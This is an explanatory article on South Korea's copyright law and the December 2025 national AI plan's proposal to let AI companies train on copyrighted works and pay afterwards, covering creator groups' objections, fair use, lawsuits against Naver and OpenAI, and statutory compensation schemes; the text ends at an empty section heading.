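# Korean creator groups' challenge to the copyright proposals in the national AI plan

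## Korean copyright law and the national AI plan

On 13 January 2026, sixteen organizations of South Korean writers, musicians, performers, producers and broadcasters demanded that the government withdraw item 32 of its draft national AI plan and review it in full. The National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, had published the draft AI Action Plan on 15 December 2025. In item 32, the committee recommended changing the law so that AI companies could train on copyrighted works "without legal uncertainty", in some cases using them first and paying later. Lee's *Cultural content groups demand withdrawal of AI action plan* lists the Korea Music Copyright Association among the signatories. The Asia Business Daily also lists the broadcasters' association and includes webtoons (serialized online comics) among the fields the groups represent.

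### What training copies

To build a language model, a company first collects text, much of it with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them. The company filters the text, removes duplicates and splits the rest into short units, which it stores as numbers. During training, computers load these units in batches. The model predicts the next unit, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make later predictions slightly better. Models for images and music differ in detail but start from the same kind of collection. The finished model consists of parameters and contains no stored files, although models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text almost word for word. The company therefore makes copies before anyone uses the finished model, when it saves web pages, creates the cleaned dataset and loads batches into memory.

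Korea's Copyright Act defines copying broadly. In the translation published by Japan's copyright information centre (著作権情報センター, *外国著作権法令集(65)*, 2026), reproduction means fixing a work in a physical medium "temporarily or permanently", or making it anew, by any method (Article 2). Authors hold the exclusive right to do this (Article 16). The right begins when they create the work, without registration (Article 10), and normally lasts until 70 years after their death. Most of what a crawler collects from the open web is therefore under copyright, including blog posts and amateur fiction that were never meant for sale. Statutes, court rulings and bare factual news items are not protected, and anyone may use most works that the state owns.

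Two more exclusive rights can apply, mostly after training. The right of public transmission (Article 18) covers sending a work to the public or making it available to them. It is relevant if a developer posts its dataset online or a chatbot's answer contains a recognizable piece of someone's text. The right to make derivative works (Article 22) covers translations, arrangements and adaptations, and is relevant when a model's output reworks a particular original.

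A single recording can involve several owners. The composer and lyricist own the song, but the singer has a separate right over copies of the performance (Article 69), the record producer over copies of the recording (Article 78), and a station that airs it over copies of the broadcast (Article 84). Lawyers call these last three neighbouring rights. Performers, producers and broadcasters joined writers and composers in the January statement because a developer that copies a television music show without permission may be infringing the rights of all of them. Database makers have a shorter right, lasting five years. Under Article 93, even copying individual entries can infringe it if the copying is repeated or systematic, as crawling is almost by definition, and conflicts with the database's normal use.

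A developer could argue that machine copying of this sort is not "use" of a work, and SPRi, a Korean institute for software policy, sets out a version of that argument. On this view, copyright concerns people who read, watch or listen. Machine learning processes a dataset without anyone enjoying the works in it and without conveying their expression to anyone, so the copying is "non-expressive" and cannot infringe. The argument is somewhat persuasive as an account of what copyright is for, but it is harder to reconcile with the definition in Article 2, which doesn't require a particular purpose or a human audience. It is also weaker whenever a model outputs recognizable passages. Article 35-2 allows temporary copies that a computer makes while someone uses a work, but it does not apply where the use itself infringes, and a stored dataset is hardly temporary. The non-expressive argument is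 stronger under the fair use clause, where purpose is an explicit consideration.

### Permission and its exceptions

Anyone who wants to use someone else's work ordinarily gets a licence, which is permission in advance, usually for an agreed fee. Under Article 46 of the Act, the rights holder grants the licence, and the licensee may use the work only in the manner and on the conditions agreed. Nobody can negotiate separately with every songwriter in the country, so many rights holders use a collecting society, which licenses the works of many owners together, collects the money and distributes it. The Korea Music Copyright Association does this for music. An AI company can contact a collecting society where one exists, but it has nobody to contact for permission to use an anonymous forum post.

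Some countries have dealt with this through a text and data mining exception, which, under stated conditions, allows works to be copied for automated analysis without permission. One possible condition is an opt-out, which makes the copying lawful unless the rights holder has refused in a recognized form, such as a machine-readable notice on a website. A rights holder who does nothing therefore gives up the right to refuse, which a licensing rule would have preserved.

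Korea had no text and data mining exception when the committee drafted the plan. The exceptions in the Copyright Act include ones for court proceedings, school teaching, quotation, private copying, libraries and accessible formats for disabled readers, but none easily covers a commercial developer. Private copying must be non-commercial and stay within the household or a similarly small circle. Article 35-4 comes closest because it mentions analysis, but it only lets public cultural institutions copy, without profit, works in their own holdings whose owners they have searched for and failed to find. This was still the case after the amendments of 10 February 2026, according to 著作権情報センター. In May 2026, foreign rights holders wrote to the Korean government about an exception it was "considering". Their letter is available as *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026)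 from IMPF, an international association of independent music publishers.

Korean law already has a few cases in which a copyright owner is paid but cannot refuse the use. For example, publishers may include published works in school textbooks if they pay a rate the culture minister sets (Article 25). Someone who has searched properly and still cannot find the owner of a published work may use it with the minister's approval, after paying compensation to the Korea Copyright Commission (Article 50). According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training*, the law had so far allowed payment after use only for special purposes such as educational materials. Extending it to commercial AI training would apply it on a larger scale and arguably make it a different kind of rule.

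### Fair use

That leaves Article 35-5, officially titled "Fair Use of Works" in English, a general clause for uses that none of the specific exceptions covers. Lawmakers and civil society groups had tried to introduce a similar clause in 2005 and 2009, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance, but opponents argued that an open-ended doctrine from American case law did not belong in a civil law system, where courts work mainly from detailed codes. The free trade agreement between Korea and the United States removed that obstacle, although it only allowed a fair use clause and did not require one. The National Assembly added the clause in December 2011 as Article 35-3. It became Article 35-5 in 2019, so older commentary uses the earlier number.

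The drafters joined two models. The first paragraph comes from the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties, which confines exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. Article 35-5 uses the second and third of those steps: a person may use a work if doing so does not conflict with the ordinary way of using works and does not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The second paragraph follows the American statute. In deciding whether a use qualifies, one must consider matters such as:

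1. the purpose and character of the use;
2. the type and purpose of the work;
3. the proportion of the whole work that the user took, and how important that part is;
4. the effect of the use on the work's current or potential market or value.

The wording allows for other considerations, and no factor has a fixed weight. In a dispute over AI training, the factors can favor different sides. Under the first factor, a developer can argue that it copies works to extract patterns and that nobody reads the copies. A rights holder can reply that the purpose is to build a commercial product, perhaps one that produces the same kind of work. The second factor may apply differently to a factual news report than to a novel. The third appears to weigh against developers, since training normally uses entire works. The clause measures the share of the work used, so it doesn't matter that each work is a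 tiny part of the dataset.

The fourth factor is probably the most contested. If "potential market" includes a market for selling works as training data, then the owner loses a sale with every unlicensed use, and the more licences AI companies sign, the weaker their fair use defence becomes. Developers can object that this reasoning is circular, because the owner loses a fee only if the law already requires a licence. The text of Article 35-5 does not settle the point, so a court has to decide it on the facts of one dispute, after the copying has taken place.

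A company that guesses wrong can face an order to stop, statutory damages (sums within limits set in advance by law) and criminal penalties, all of which appear among the headings in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Copyright Act*. Article 37 adds a smaller obligation, requiring people who rely on the Act's exceptions to indicate the source of the work in a reasonable way. It exempts private copying, libraries and several other cases, but not fair use. It is unclear what a reasonable indication of source would be for a dataset of billions of pages.

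### The committee and the force of its plan

The AI industry complains that nobody can know in advance whether a given training run is lawful. The committee took up this complaint in the final version of its plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), which calls the criteria of Article 35-5 vague. The committee argues that companies therefore need the consent of individual owners, and that the time and money this takes make good data hard to get, especially for small firms. The criteria are indeed vague, but the two sides disagree about whether the remedy is to dispense with consent or to make it easier to obtain.

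The committee, whose name is also translated as the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, held its launch ceremony on 8 September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung chairs it, and its stated aim is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It says it held about a hundred meetings in its first three months. Its remit ranges from data centres and defence to welfare, so copyright takes up only a few pages of the plan. The draft had 98 tasks, according to MLex's *South Korea AI council discusses AI-related copyright issues with stakeholders* (2026). The committee adopted the final version, which has 99 tasks, in February 2026.

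Each task consists of recommendations to ministries, generally due in a specified quarter. The final plan contains 326 recommendations, four in five of them due within 2026. Two ministries matter for copyright. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (the Culture Ministry) is responsible for the Copyright Act, sets the compensation rates under it and draws up the national programme for copyright protection. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry) is responsible for AI policy and leads 121 of the recommendations, far more than any other ministry. In item 32, however, the Culture Ministry leads four of the six recommendations and the Science Ministry two, according to the list in 국가인공지능전략위원회, so the committee mainly asked the ministry responsible for protecting copyright to loosen it.

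The plan's recommendations do not by themselves change anyone's rights, so an AI company cannot use them as a defence in court and a songwriter keeps any existing claim. The National Assembly must pass a law to change those rights, and under item 32 the ministries are to bring bills before it. Without new legislation, ministries can still take steps such as issuing guidelines on fair use or publishing model contracts. These may well influence how companies behave, but a ministry's interpretation of Article 35-5 does not amend the article.

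The plan was technically only a recommendation, but Korea JoongAng Daily judged that the government would probably carry out the proposal as it stood once a plenary session under the president had approved the plan. That seems a fair judgment, since the president chairs the body that set the ministry's deadline. The likelihood of adoption also helps to explain why the groups issued their statement while the text was still a draft.

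### The AI Basic Act

The plan is separate from the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI. According to Choi's *Shaping AI*, the National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act promotes the AI industry and places transparency and safety duties on AI businesses, with extra obligations for "high-impact" systems. It also provides for the committee and for a national master plan, which for 2026 to 2028 is the AI Action Plan. None of the article headings in the version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) mentions copyright, and the closest, Article 15, concerns government policy on training data. In May 2025, before the Act took effect, fifteen creator organizations asked for it to require AI companies to obey copyright law and disclose the works they train on, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mandate Disclosure of Training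 Works and Compliance with Copyright Law*.

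## Disputes over AI training in Korea before the plan

In July 2020, more than five years before the committee published its draft, the government proposed letting AI developers copy works without permission. The proposal was one of many changes in a planned full revision of the Copyright Act. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Promote Comprehensive Revision of the Copyright Act*, the revision would include an exemption for large-scale data analysis, such as the use of text collections to develop AI. Officials also wanted it to address live streaming, works made by employees and the unauthorized use of celebrities' names and faces.

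### The exemption that never passed

The Culture Ministry wrote the exemption into its draft of the new Act, and Do Jong-hwan, a poet and former culture minister, was lead sponsor of a bill with such a clause in the National Assembly in 2021. The clause allowed people to copy and transmit works for "information analysis". *텍스트・데이터 마이닝 과정의 저작물 이용 면책 규정 신설안에 대한 소고* (김성원, 최상민 and 이수원, 2023) traces the clause to a worry that fair use gave AI and big data businesses too little legal certainty. The committee gave almost the same reason in its plan five years after the bill.

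The exemption applied only if the user was not copying a work so that people could perceive or enjoy the thoughts and feelings in it. A researcher who counts words in ten thousand novels plainly meets this condition. A company training a chatbot is a harder case. Nobody reads the novels during training, but the company may well want its customers to read the fiction the model writes afterwards, and it isn't obvious which purpose should count.

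Legal scholars disagreed about whether the clause was needed, since the existing fair use clause might already cover the same copying. The study *텍스트데이터 마이닝tdm 관련 저작권법상 쟁점 검토* raises a different problem, which is that the drafters applied the same exemption to the rights of database makers, although copyright protects creative expression and the database right protects investment. The objection seems good, because the argument that a machine does not enjoy the prose it copies may answer a novelist but does not address a database maker's complaint that someone took the results of its spending.

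In September 2023 another amendment came before the Assembly's culture committee. According to The Asia Business Daily's *The Government's Perception of AI Copyright Changed in Just One Month*, it went further, allowing copying without permission, under certain conditions, for creating derivative works as well as for information analysis.

On 24 August 2023 Naver, which runs Korea's leading search and news portal, unveiled a language model called HyperCLOVA X and told reporters that its training so far rested on existing rules and terms of service. Before the end of the month, an association of online newspapers opposed any text and data mining exemption and demanded payment for training on news. The association argued in a statement that unpaid use would discourage the people who produce news and eventually shrink the AI industry too, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized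 Use of News by AI Constitutes Copyright Infringement*.

None of these bills passed before the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, when pending bills lapsed. Opposition from the press was probably only part of the reason. The 2021 clause depended on a rewrite of the whole Act, which gave people many other provisions to argue about. The likely beneficiaries also changed while the bill was pending. In 2020 the exemption could be seen as a technical rule about data analysis, but by 2023 it would have covered companies whose products write articles.

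### The guidebook, the industry and the creators

The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism took the question to a working group on generative AI and copyright, which met in three rounds in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The ministry published a guidebook on 27 December 2023, according to its slides *AI-Outputs in the media* (2025). In it, the ministry gave AI companies non-binding advice to secure the right to use works beforehand, with appropriate payment, to avoid disputes.

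The technology industry did not accept that it needed such rights. In response to a 2024 Korea Copyright Commission survey on AI and copyright, CCIA, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, said that training without permission is already fair use under Article 35-5. It argued that developers copy works to extract facts, patterns and trends, which copyright does not protect. It also argued that the copies cannot replace the originals in the market because the public never sees them, and that any single work usually has little influence on the finished model. CCIA would hold users responsible for infringing output they request, just as the law holds people who misuse video recorders responsible rather than the manufacturers.

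The market argument is the easiest of these to attack, because CCIA considered whether the training copies compete with the originals, but the finished model can also produce articles and songs that compete with them. On lost licence fees, CCIA argued that companies sign licences only in particular situations, such as for unusually valuable material or easier access, and that this may show the market is working. It also conceded that there could be grounds for payment where a developer designs a system to reproduce protected expression.

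CCIA held that the law already allowed training, but it also asked for a text and data mining exception, open to commercial users and free of conditions. It wanted the exception for certainty, which suggests that companies were not comfortable relying on fair use. CCIA saw no need to write an opt-out into the exception, because website owners can already use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. It warned that a duty to get consent would favor the richest developers, since only they could afford to license large datasets from the most important owners.

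CCIA also rejected any duty to record or disclose training data. It argued that people do not have to log what they read, that records on this scale would be expensive and could reveal trade secrets, and that there is little point in recording which works were used if training is fair use. The last argument is circular, because an author can hardly argue the fair use factors on the amount taken and the harm to the market without knowing whether the company used the work.

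The fifteen organizations made much the same complaint in their joint statement at the Broadcasting Center in Seoul on 14 May 2025. They said that major Korean AI companies were refusing to disclose their training data on the pretext of trade secrets, so creators could not find out how the companies used their work. They added that creators who sued anyway would carry a heavy burden of proof against a large corporation. The Asia Business Daily's *Creator Organizations Urge Establishment of Compensation System for AI Training* reports that the groups wanted a fair payment system as well as the disclosure and copyright duties they sought in the AI Basic Act. They did not oppose AI itself and called its advance inevitable.

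This coalition overlapped with the one that formed in January 2026. The Korean Broadcasters Association signed both statements. The Asia Business Daily and MLex's *South Korean creative industries demand better legal protections from AI companies* (2025) also list the Directors Guild of Korea and national associations for writers and fine artists among the May signatories. The May groups represented literature, broadcasting, film, music, fine arts and photography, and the January coalition also included performers and producers. The groups' demands changed more than their membership. In May they asked for new duties on AI companies, and by January they were trying to stop the government from weakening their existing rights.

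In between, the ministry appeared to be moving away from an exemption. On 6 November 2025 a member of the working group told Yoo (2025) that its discussions were leaning toward a hybrid of American-style fair use and the European Union's opt-out. Three weeks later the ministry announced that Korea was unlikely to adopt a text and data mining exemption, the kind of clause the ministry had once drafted, and would instead adapt the existing system on the basis of fair use. The working group had first reviewed the experience of countries with such exemptions, according to MLex's *South Korea unlikely to adopt TDM exemption for AI developers, ministry says* (2025). The announcement came 18 days before the committee published a plan that asked the ministry to change the law.

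### The broadcasters' case against Naver

While the ministry deliberated, KBS, MBC and SBS, the country's three main terrestrial broadcasters, went to court. The dispute began in December 2023, when the Korean Broadcasters Association, which has 39 members, wrote to Naver, Kakao, Google Korea and other technology companies to say they could not train AI on its members' material without separate talks on payment. The warning covered all audio and video as well as news, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Inevitable Has Happened*. The association then made two formal requests to Naver for payment and for measures against further infringement. It said Naver gave no clear response and refused to disclose what material it had used or how it had obtained it, Lee (2025) reports in *Broadcasters sue Naver for copyright violations*.

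The three broadcasters sued Naver on 13 January 2025, exactly a year before the joint statement against item 32. They accuse the company of infringing their copyright and breaking the Unfair Competition Prevention Act by training HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X on their news. They want damages and a ban on the training.

Plaintiffs in such cases often struggle to prove that a company used their work. That should be less of a problem here, because Naver has officially acknowledged training on news, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Newspaper Association's First Sanction on 'AI News Learning'*. The main question is whether Naver was entitled to do so. At a hearing on 8 September 2026, Naver again argued that its content-sharing contracts with the broadcasters permitted the training, and that the training was fair use in any case (Yoo, 2026, *Naver maintains contracts shield it from broadcasters'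 AI copyright claims*).

If the judges accept the contract defence and find that the broadcasters had already agreed to this use, they need not decide whether fair use under Article 35-5 covers AI training. Songwriters and novelists without such contracts would then learn little from the ruling. If the judges reject the defence, they will probably have to address fair use.

Lee reports that Naver later revised its terms and stopped using news without consent, after protests from the media. One of its executives repeated to the National Assembly in October 2025 that it had stopped, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver* (2025). The broadcasters could ask why Naver needed new terms if the old ones already allowed training. Naver could fairly reply that a company may change its terms to keep its partners happy without admitting that it broke the law.

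The ninth and last hearing took place at the Seoul Central District Court on 1 December 2026. *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고* (이, 2026) lists four issues the two sides argued that day: how far the terms reach, whether the news items qualify as copyrighted works, whether Naver competed unfairly, and how much it should pay if it loses. The second issue arises because the Copyright Act does not protect bare factual news. A reporter's wording, a presenter's script or an edited film can still qualify, so the broadcasters may win on some items and lose on others. Where copyright does not protect an item, they can fall back on the unfair competition claim, since that law can protect the product of substantial investment or effort.

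The broadcasters estimated their loss at 41.0 to 47.7 billion won, based on what their news costs to produce and on a 2025 study of how to price news for AI use. Production cost alone seems a doubtful measure. Naver's training did not stop the broadcasters from airing the news or selling it to others, and the cost of making a report does not show what an AI developer would have paid for it. A method for pricing a licence is more relevant, though it assumes that Naver needed one.

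Their lawyer closed by asking the court to examine both defences strictly, arguing that Korean law requires anyone who uses the results of another person's work to pay, and that exceptions are not granted lightly. A collecting society for literature and art filed a supporting opinion, pointing out that the outcome could affect all copyright owners. The judges will rule on 4 February 2027, in the first Korean decision on whether an AI company may train on a news organization's work.

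### The newspapers' complaint

On 28 December 2023, the Korea Newspaper Association asked the Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, to correct Naver's partnership terms. It wanted the terms to guarantee payment for AI training. It also wanted the government to make Naver disclose how much news it had used, because publishers could not calculate a fee without knowing. News made up 13.1 percent of Naver's AI data, a substantial share, but that figure doesn't determine the price, since a large volume of routine reports could be worth less to a developer than a small archive of investigations.

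In April 2025 the association filed a formal complaint against Naver. It objected to the AI training itself, to Naver's refusal to disclose the data and to the unauthorized use of news in an AI-assisted search service. MLex's *Naver faces complaint over AI training from South Korean newspapers* (2025) reports that the legal grounds were Naver's alleged abuse of its dominance in search and online news distribution, and of the superior bargaining position it gets from its news contracts with publishers.

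Publishers could use the bargaining argument to answer the contract defence in the broadcasters' case. If Naver says that they agreed to the training, they can reply that they depend on its portal for readers and had little choice about the terms. The association also hoped the complaint would lead the Commission to investigate how Naver used the articles, which Naver had declined to tell publishers. It planned to bring complaints against OpenAI and Google later. As of December 2026, there is no known decision by the Commission on the Naver complaint.

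### The suit against OpenAI

On 23 February 2026, two days before the committee adopted its final plan, KBS, MBC and SBS sued OpenAI in the same Seoul court. They allege that it scraped their news on a large scale to train ChatGPT, and they want damages and an order to stop. No Korean broadcaster had sued a global AI company before, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*.

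The broadcasters' association complained that OpenAI pays foreign publishers but refused to negotiate with the three Korean companies. One foreign deal, with News Corporation, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, is worth 250 million dollars over several years. Such deals could help the broadcasters on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, by showing that OpenAI already pays for news. OpenAI could answer that the deals also cover other rights, such as displaying articles, and so are weak evidence of the price of training rights alone.

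The Asia Business Daily expects proving harm to be the difficult part and cites an American court's dismissal of a claim by two news sites against OpenAI. That claim was brought under an American statute on the removal of copyright notices, so it is a poor guide to how a Korean court will treat a claim about copying. OpenAI appears to have no news supply contract with the three broadcasters. Without one, it cannot use Naver's contract defence, and the court will find it harder to avoid the fair use question.

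## The December 2025 draft and its rule of paying after use

No Korean court had ruled on AI training when the committee published its draft plan on 15 December 2025. The committee proposed in item 32 to settle the question by statute. It wanted "explicit exceptions under the Copyright Act" for collecting and analyzing data available on the web (English wording from Salivio, 2026, *South Korea AI copyright plan sparks creator backlash*). The Culture Ministry was to have an amendment ready by the second quarter of 2026. The Science Ministry was to prepare a parallel change, either in the AI Basic Act or in a special act on AI.

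The two ministries were also to issue standard contracts for licensing and transferring copyright for AI training. These would mainly have helped with works outside the exception. Stephens, in *Korea's AI Action Plan*, a post on his copyright blog, calls the templates heavy-handed intervention that would stifle voluntary deals. That seems overstated, since a template need not bind anyone who prefers other terms, and a small publisher without a lawyer might find one useful. He is more convincing when he argues that developers have less reason to buy licences once they can use most works without them. If so, the exception would shrink the market that the committee wanted to build.

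According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the committee had in mind both material on the open web whose owners are difficult to identify and works whose owners are easy to identify but have not explicitly opted out. The case for dropping permission is much stronger when the owner can't be identified, because there is nobody to ask. A developer can ask a newspaper or an illustrator who signs her pictures, and would skip this only because it is slow and costs money. Newspapers and professional illustrators probably also produce much of what developers most want.

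The committee was considering three safeguards: developers would not train on works whose owners had opted out, would disclose the scope of their training data, and would take measures to stop models from reproducing originals. Disclosure matters most for payment, because owners can't bill a company if they don't know it used their work. The sixteen groups later objected that most individual creators lack the technical means to opt out. Stephens also points out that the committee explained little about how payments would be calculated or delivered.

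### The case for paying later

Baek Eun-ok, a professor of computer software engineering at Hanyang University, headed the committee's data subcommittee. She told Korea JoongAng Daily that legal uncertainty was leading AI developers "not to use data at all". She proposed that the law broadly allow training while the government built a system to pay creators fairly.

Her argument is strongest when the draft's rule is compared with what creators were already getting. A cautious company that cannot tell whether a use is lawful leaves the work alone, even if a court would have allowed it, so the company gets no data and the owner gets no fee. A less cautious company trains on the work without disclosing it, and the owner again gets nothing. If the law allowed the training and required payment, both companies could use the work and would owe the owner money.

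A committee official also said that the market could take several more years to produce copyright deals, while foreign models had already trained on virtually all public internet data. Copyright is territorial, so copying on servers abroad generally falls under the law of the country where it takes place. A Korean company that trains at home could therefore be sued for the same kind of copying that a foreign competitor did years ago under more favorable rules.

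Baek's factual claim is too broad. Naver, Korea's best-known developer, acknowledged training on news, so it was using data whose status was in dispute. The claim may well be true of startups, which cannot afford a long lawsuit. The official's argument shows that Korean developers are at a disadvantage, but not that Korean creators should bear the cost of removing it. The government could instead help companies buy data, and the Science Ministry later said it would apply a research tax credit to purchases of training data.

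### The Culture Ministry's fair use guide

Meanwhile, the Culture Ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission were working on the same uncertainty without changing the law. They had set up a subcommittee to draft a guide on when AI training counts as fair use, and shared the draft with a wider group on 27 November 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Use Standards for Training Generative AI on Copyrighted Works*, they scheduled a public presentation for 4 December, eleven days before the committee published its plan. The committee knew about the guide, but in item 32, Stephens notes, it predicted that guidelines alone were unlikely to remove the uncertainty or the risk of litigation.

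Industry groups disliked the guide for a different reason. *KMCA Responds to Venture Industry Concerns Over Culture Ministry's AI Guidelines*, in The Asia Business Daily, summarizes the December draft as generally denying fair use to commercial AI development, the copying of entire works and web crawling. Read that way, the guide would have ruled out almost every commercial language model. On 17 December a council of venture business associations asked for a review, arguing that the guide would hold back startups. The Korea Music Copyright Association replied five days later that the draft contained no such automatic rule. It said a commercial use could still be fair use if it was sufficiently new and did not harm the existing market for the work.

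The ministry and the commission published the final guide on 26 February 2026, the day after the committee adopted its plan. In it they state that neither a commercial purpose nor crawling rules out fair use by itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commercial Crawling Also Allowed If Criteria Are Met*. It is hard to tell how much they conceded to the venture groups, since the music association had already interpreted the draft that way.

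The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *「생성형 인공지능의 저작물 학습에 대한 저작권법상 "공정이용" 안내서」 발간*, describes how the guide applies the four factors of Article 35-5 to training:

1. **Purpose and character.** A developer's position is weaker if it uses a work for the same purpose as the original or for profit. How it got the work can also matter, for example if it used a pirated copy or bypassed copy protection.
2. **Type of work.** Novels, films, art and music, which people enjoy for their own sake, are harder to use than factual works. Unpublished works are harder to use than published ones.
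3. **Amount taken.** Copying an entire work counts against the developer, but this factor may favor the developer if its purpose made complete copying unavoidable.
4. **Market effect.** What matters is whether the use replaces demand for the original or for works derived from it, in markets that exist or are reasonably likely to develop. Lost opportunities to license are part of this.

The ministry and the commission give developers some relief on the third factor but favor rights holders on the fourth, where they count lost licensing opportunities despite the objection that doing so is circular.

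The guide also contains hypothetical cases. *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes several of them. In one, an education company buys hundreds of digital textbooks, trains a model on them and uses it to compile new textbooks. The ministry and the commission consider this likely infringement, even though the company paid for every book, because its products could take sales from the publishers. In another, a company analyzes lawfully purchased films and dramas to study how criminals move and to develop crime-prevention technology. The ministry and the commission consider this fair use, even if the company makes a profit, because it doesn't reproduce the films' expression and nobody would buy its software as a substitute for seeing them.

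Both companies are commercial and both bought their material, so the different results come from the effect on the market. That test is usable for a product with one clear purpose, but much less helpful for a general chatbot, which might summarize the news for one customer, write a textbook exercise for another and fix a spreadsheet for a third. The committee wanted to help companies that train such models on the open web, but these companies cannot easily tell which of the examples they resemble.

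Accounts of the guide differ on how much a breach of access rules matters. Shin & Kim treat a developer's method of access as one consideration under the first factor. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Trained on Millions of Books Avoids Liability* reports that fair use does not protect any data collected by bypassing robots.txt or other access restrictions. The difference could decide a case in which every other factor favored the developer. Shin & Kim also caution that the guide's examples are not official interpretations of the law and that courts will decide each case on its facts. Eight months after the guide's publication, 백 (2026), in *종이책 스캔해 AI 모델 학습… 저작권법 위반 적용은 불분명*, still described the law as unclear on whether a company may buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans.

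The committee was therefore right that the guide would leave much uncertainty, though only about training without permission. At a forum in October 2023, the Copyright Commission had already told companies to make separate contracts where fair use was unclear, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Significance of the Declaration*. Asia IP's *South Korea issues guidance on copyright and AI training data* (2026) explains that the 2026 guide starts from the same rule, that training requires prior permission unless an exception applies. A developer with a licence for a work had little to worry about, so the uncertainty was a serious problem mainly where a licence was impractical.

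An exception would also have raised new questions for the courts, such as how hard a developer must look before an owner counts as difficult to identify. Stephens adds that any exception must still pass the three-step test under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. He recommends voluntary licensing as the surest way to get certainty, which is good advice for a studio's film archive but doesn't help with an anonymous forum post.

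### How Korea pays for teaching materials

The committee did not invent use first, pay later. The best-known Korean example is in Article 25 of the Copyright Act, which covers both textbooks and copying for classes. For a university class, the scheme works as follows, according to the translation by CRIC (2026), the Japanese copyright information centre:

1. A lecturer copies part of a published work for her students, or all of it where a part would not do. She doesn't ask the owner, and the owner cannot refuse.
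2. The university owes compensation at a rate that the culture minister sets and publishes. Schools up to high school level pay nothing for classroom copying.
3. An organization that the minister has designated collects the money. Owners can claim only through this organization, which must also act for non-members who apply to it.
4. The organization announces the distribution and pays the owners it can identify.
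5. Five years after the announcement, the organization may spend what is left on public-interest purposes if the minister approves. It must keep back a reserve in case owners come forward.

The enforcement decree, which the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (2024) administers, has separate articles on the use of undistributed money and on the size of the reserve. Its drafters evidently expected that some of the money would never reach an owner.

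*수업목적 저작물 이용 가이드라인* (2015), written by a working group of ministries, university associations and rights holders' organizations, shows that it took years to get universities to pay. Between 2008 and 2011 the government designated the collecting organization, commissioned research on rates and held about ten hearings. The ministry published its first rates in April 2011 and revised them a year later, but the universities and the organization did not agree until November 2013. Payment contracts followed in 2014, after the ministry had revised the rates again. The committee official worried that market negotiations might take several years, but this statutory scheme took about six, with far fewer parties and a simpler subject than AI training would involve.

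Universities across the country then chose a blanket payment, a single sum that covers all their copying. Lecturers don't have to report every chapter they photocopy, but the collecting organization gets less information about whose work they copied, which it needs to divide the money. AI developers would very likely want a blanket payment too, since paying separately for each of several billion web pages would be impractical.

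The results so far are not encouraging. *미분배보상금의 활용 방안에 대한 연구*, a study of unclaimed compensation, found that three Korean collecting organizations were holding 42.4 billion won in undistributed compensation. They had spent more than 8 billion won on public-interest purposes, but most creators had noticed no benefit, and critics at a parliamentary audit complained that some of the money had gone to unrelated causes. *도서관보상금제도의 운영성과에 대한 분석* (정경희, 2015) examined a similar scheme for digital copying by libraries between 2004 and 2014. It found that the undistributed sums stayed high throughout and concluded that the scheme did not protect copyright owners properly.

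Libraries and universities can usually identify the author and publisher of a book they copy from its title page, but the pages a crawler saves often name neither. An AI scheme would therefore probably leave a larger share of the money undistributed unless developers kept detailed records, which they have resisted doing.

### Whether AI training is like education

Lawmakers let schools use works without permission because education serves the public. Choi Sung-jai, a law professor at Sejong University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that there should be social consensus on whether AI development has comparable value. He also warned that foreign companies could profit from training on Korean content. He cited ChatGPT, which earned money by generating pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli without paying the rights holders.

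The doubt is stronger than the example used to support it, because copyright generally protects particular works, not styles. OpenAI might owe Studio Ghibli money for copying the studio's films during training, but not merely because a new picture has a similar style.

Korean courts do not treat an educational purpose as a complete excuse either. A public institute that sets national examinations used literary and other works in its papers and later posted the papers on its website for anyone to download. A collecting society sued for damages, and the Supreme Court (대법원) dismissed the institute's appeal in *2021다272001 손해배상(지)* (2024). If a public examination body can be liable for this, a private AI company will need a better argument than general public benefit.

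But Korea has already extended compensation beyond education. Since 1986, broadcasters, many of them businesses, have been able to play commercial recordings without the consent of the performers and record producers, but they must pay them for the use. Choi's comparison is a reasonable political test for a new exception, though lawmakers have not always insisted on it. Broadcasting payments are also easier to divide, because a station can count how often it plays a song. AI training has no obvious equivalent of a play, so it is hard to say how much of the money each owner should get.

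### Works whose owners nobody can find

Article 50 covers part of the problem the committee described. A would-be user must first make a serious search, which under the enforcement decree includes checking the copyright register, asking the relevant collecting society, publishing a notice and searching online. The article excludes works by foreigners.

If the search for the owner fails, the user needs the culture minister's approval and must pay before using the work. The committee proposed letting the user pay afterwards, so only the owner would have to wait, and might never be paid.

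This procedure suits a publisher who wants to reprint one forgotten novel, but not a developer who gathers works with a crawler. In 2015 applicants paid a fee of 10,000 won per work. *도서관에서의 고아저작물 활용 및 서비스 방안 연구* (정경희, 안효질, 이호신 et al., 2015) identified this fee as an obstacle even for the National Library's digitization programme. Most training datasets contain far more than a million works, but at that rate even a million would require 10 billion won in application fees, plus compensation and the cost of a search for each work.

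The committee's argument was strongest here, since neither a licence nor the existing exception works on this scale. But when nobody knows who owns a work, the collecting organization has no one to pass the developer's payment to. Unless many owners later came forward, the payment would be closer to a tax on AI training than to income for creators. The payment might still be worth requiring, for example to fund grants for young writers, but the government would have to defend it on those grounds.

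### Compensation and licence fees

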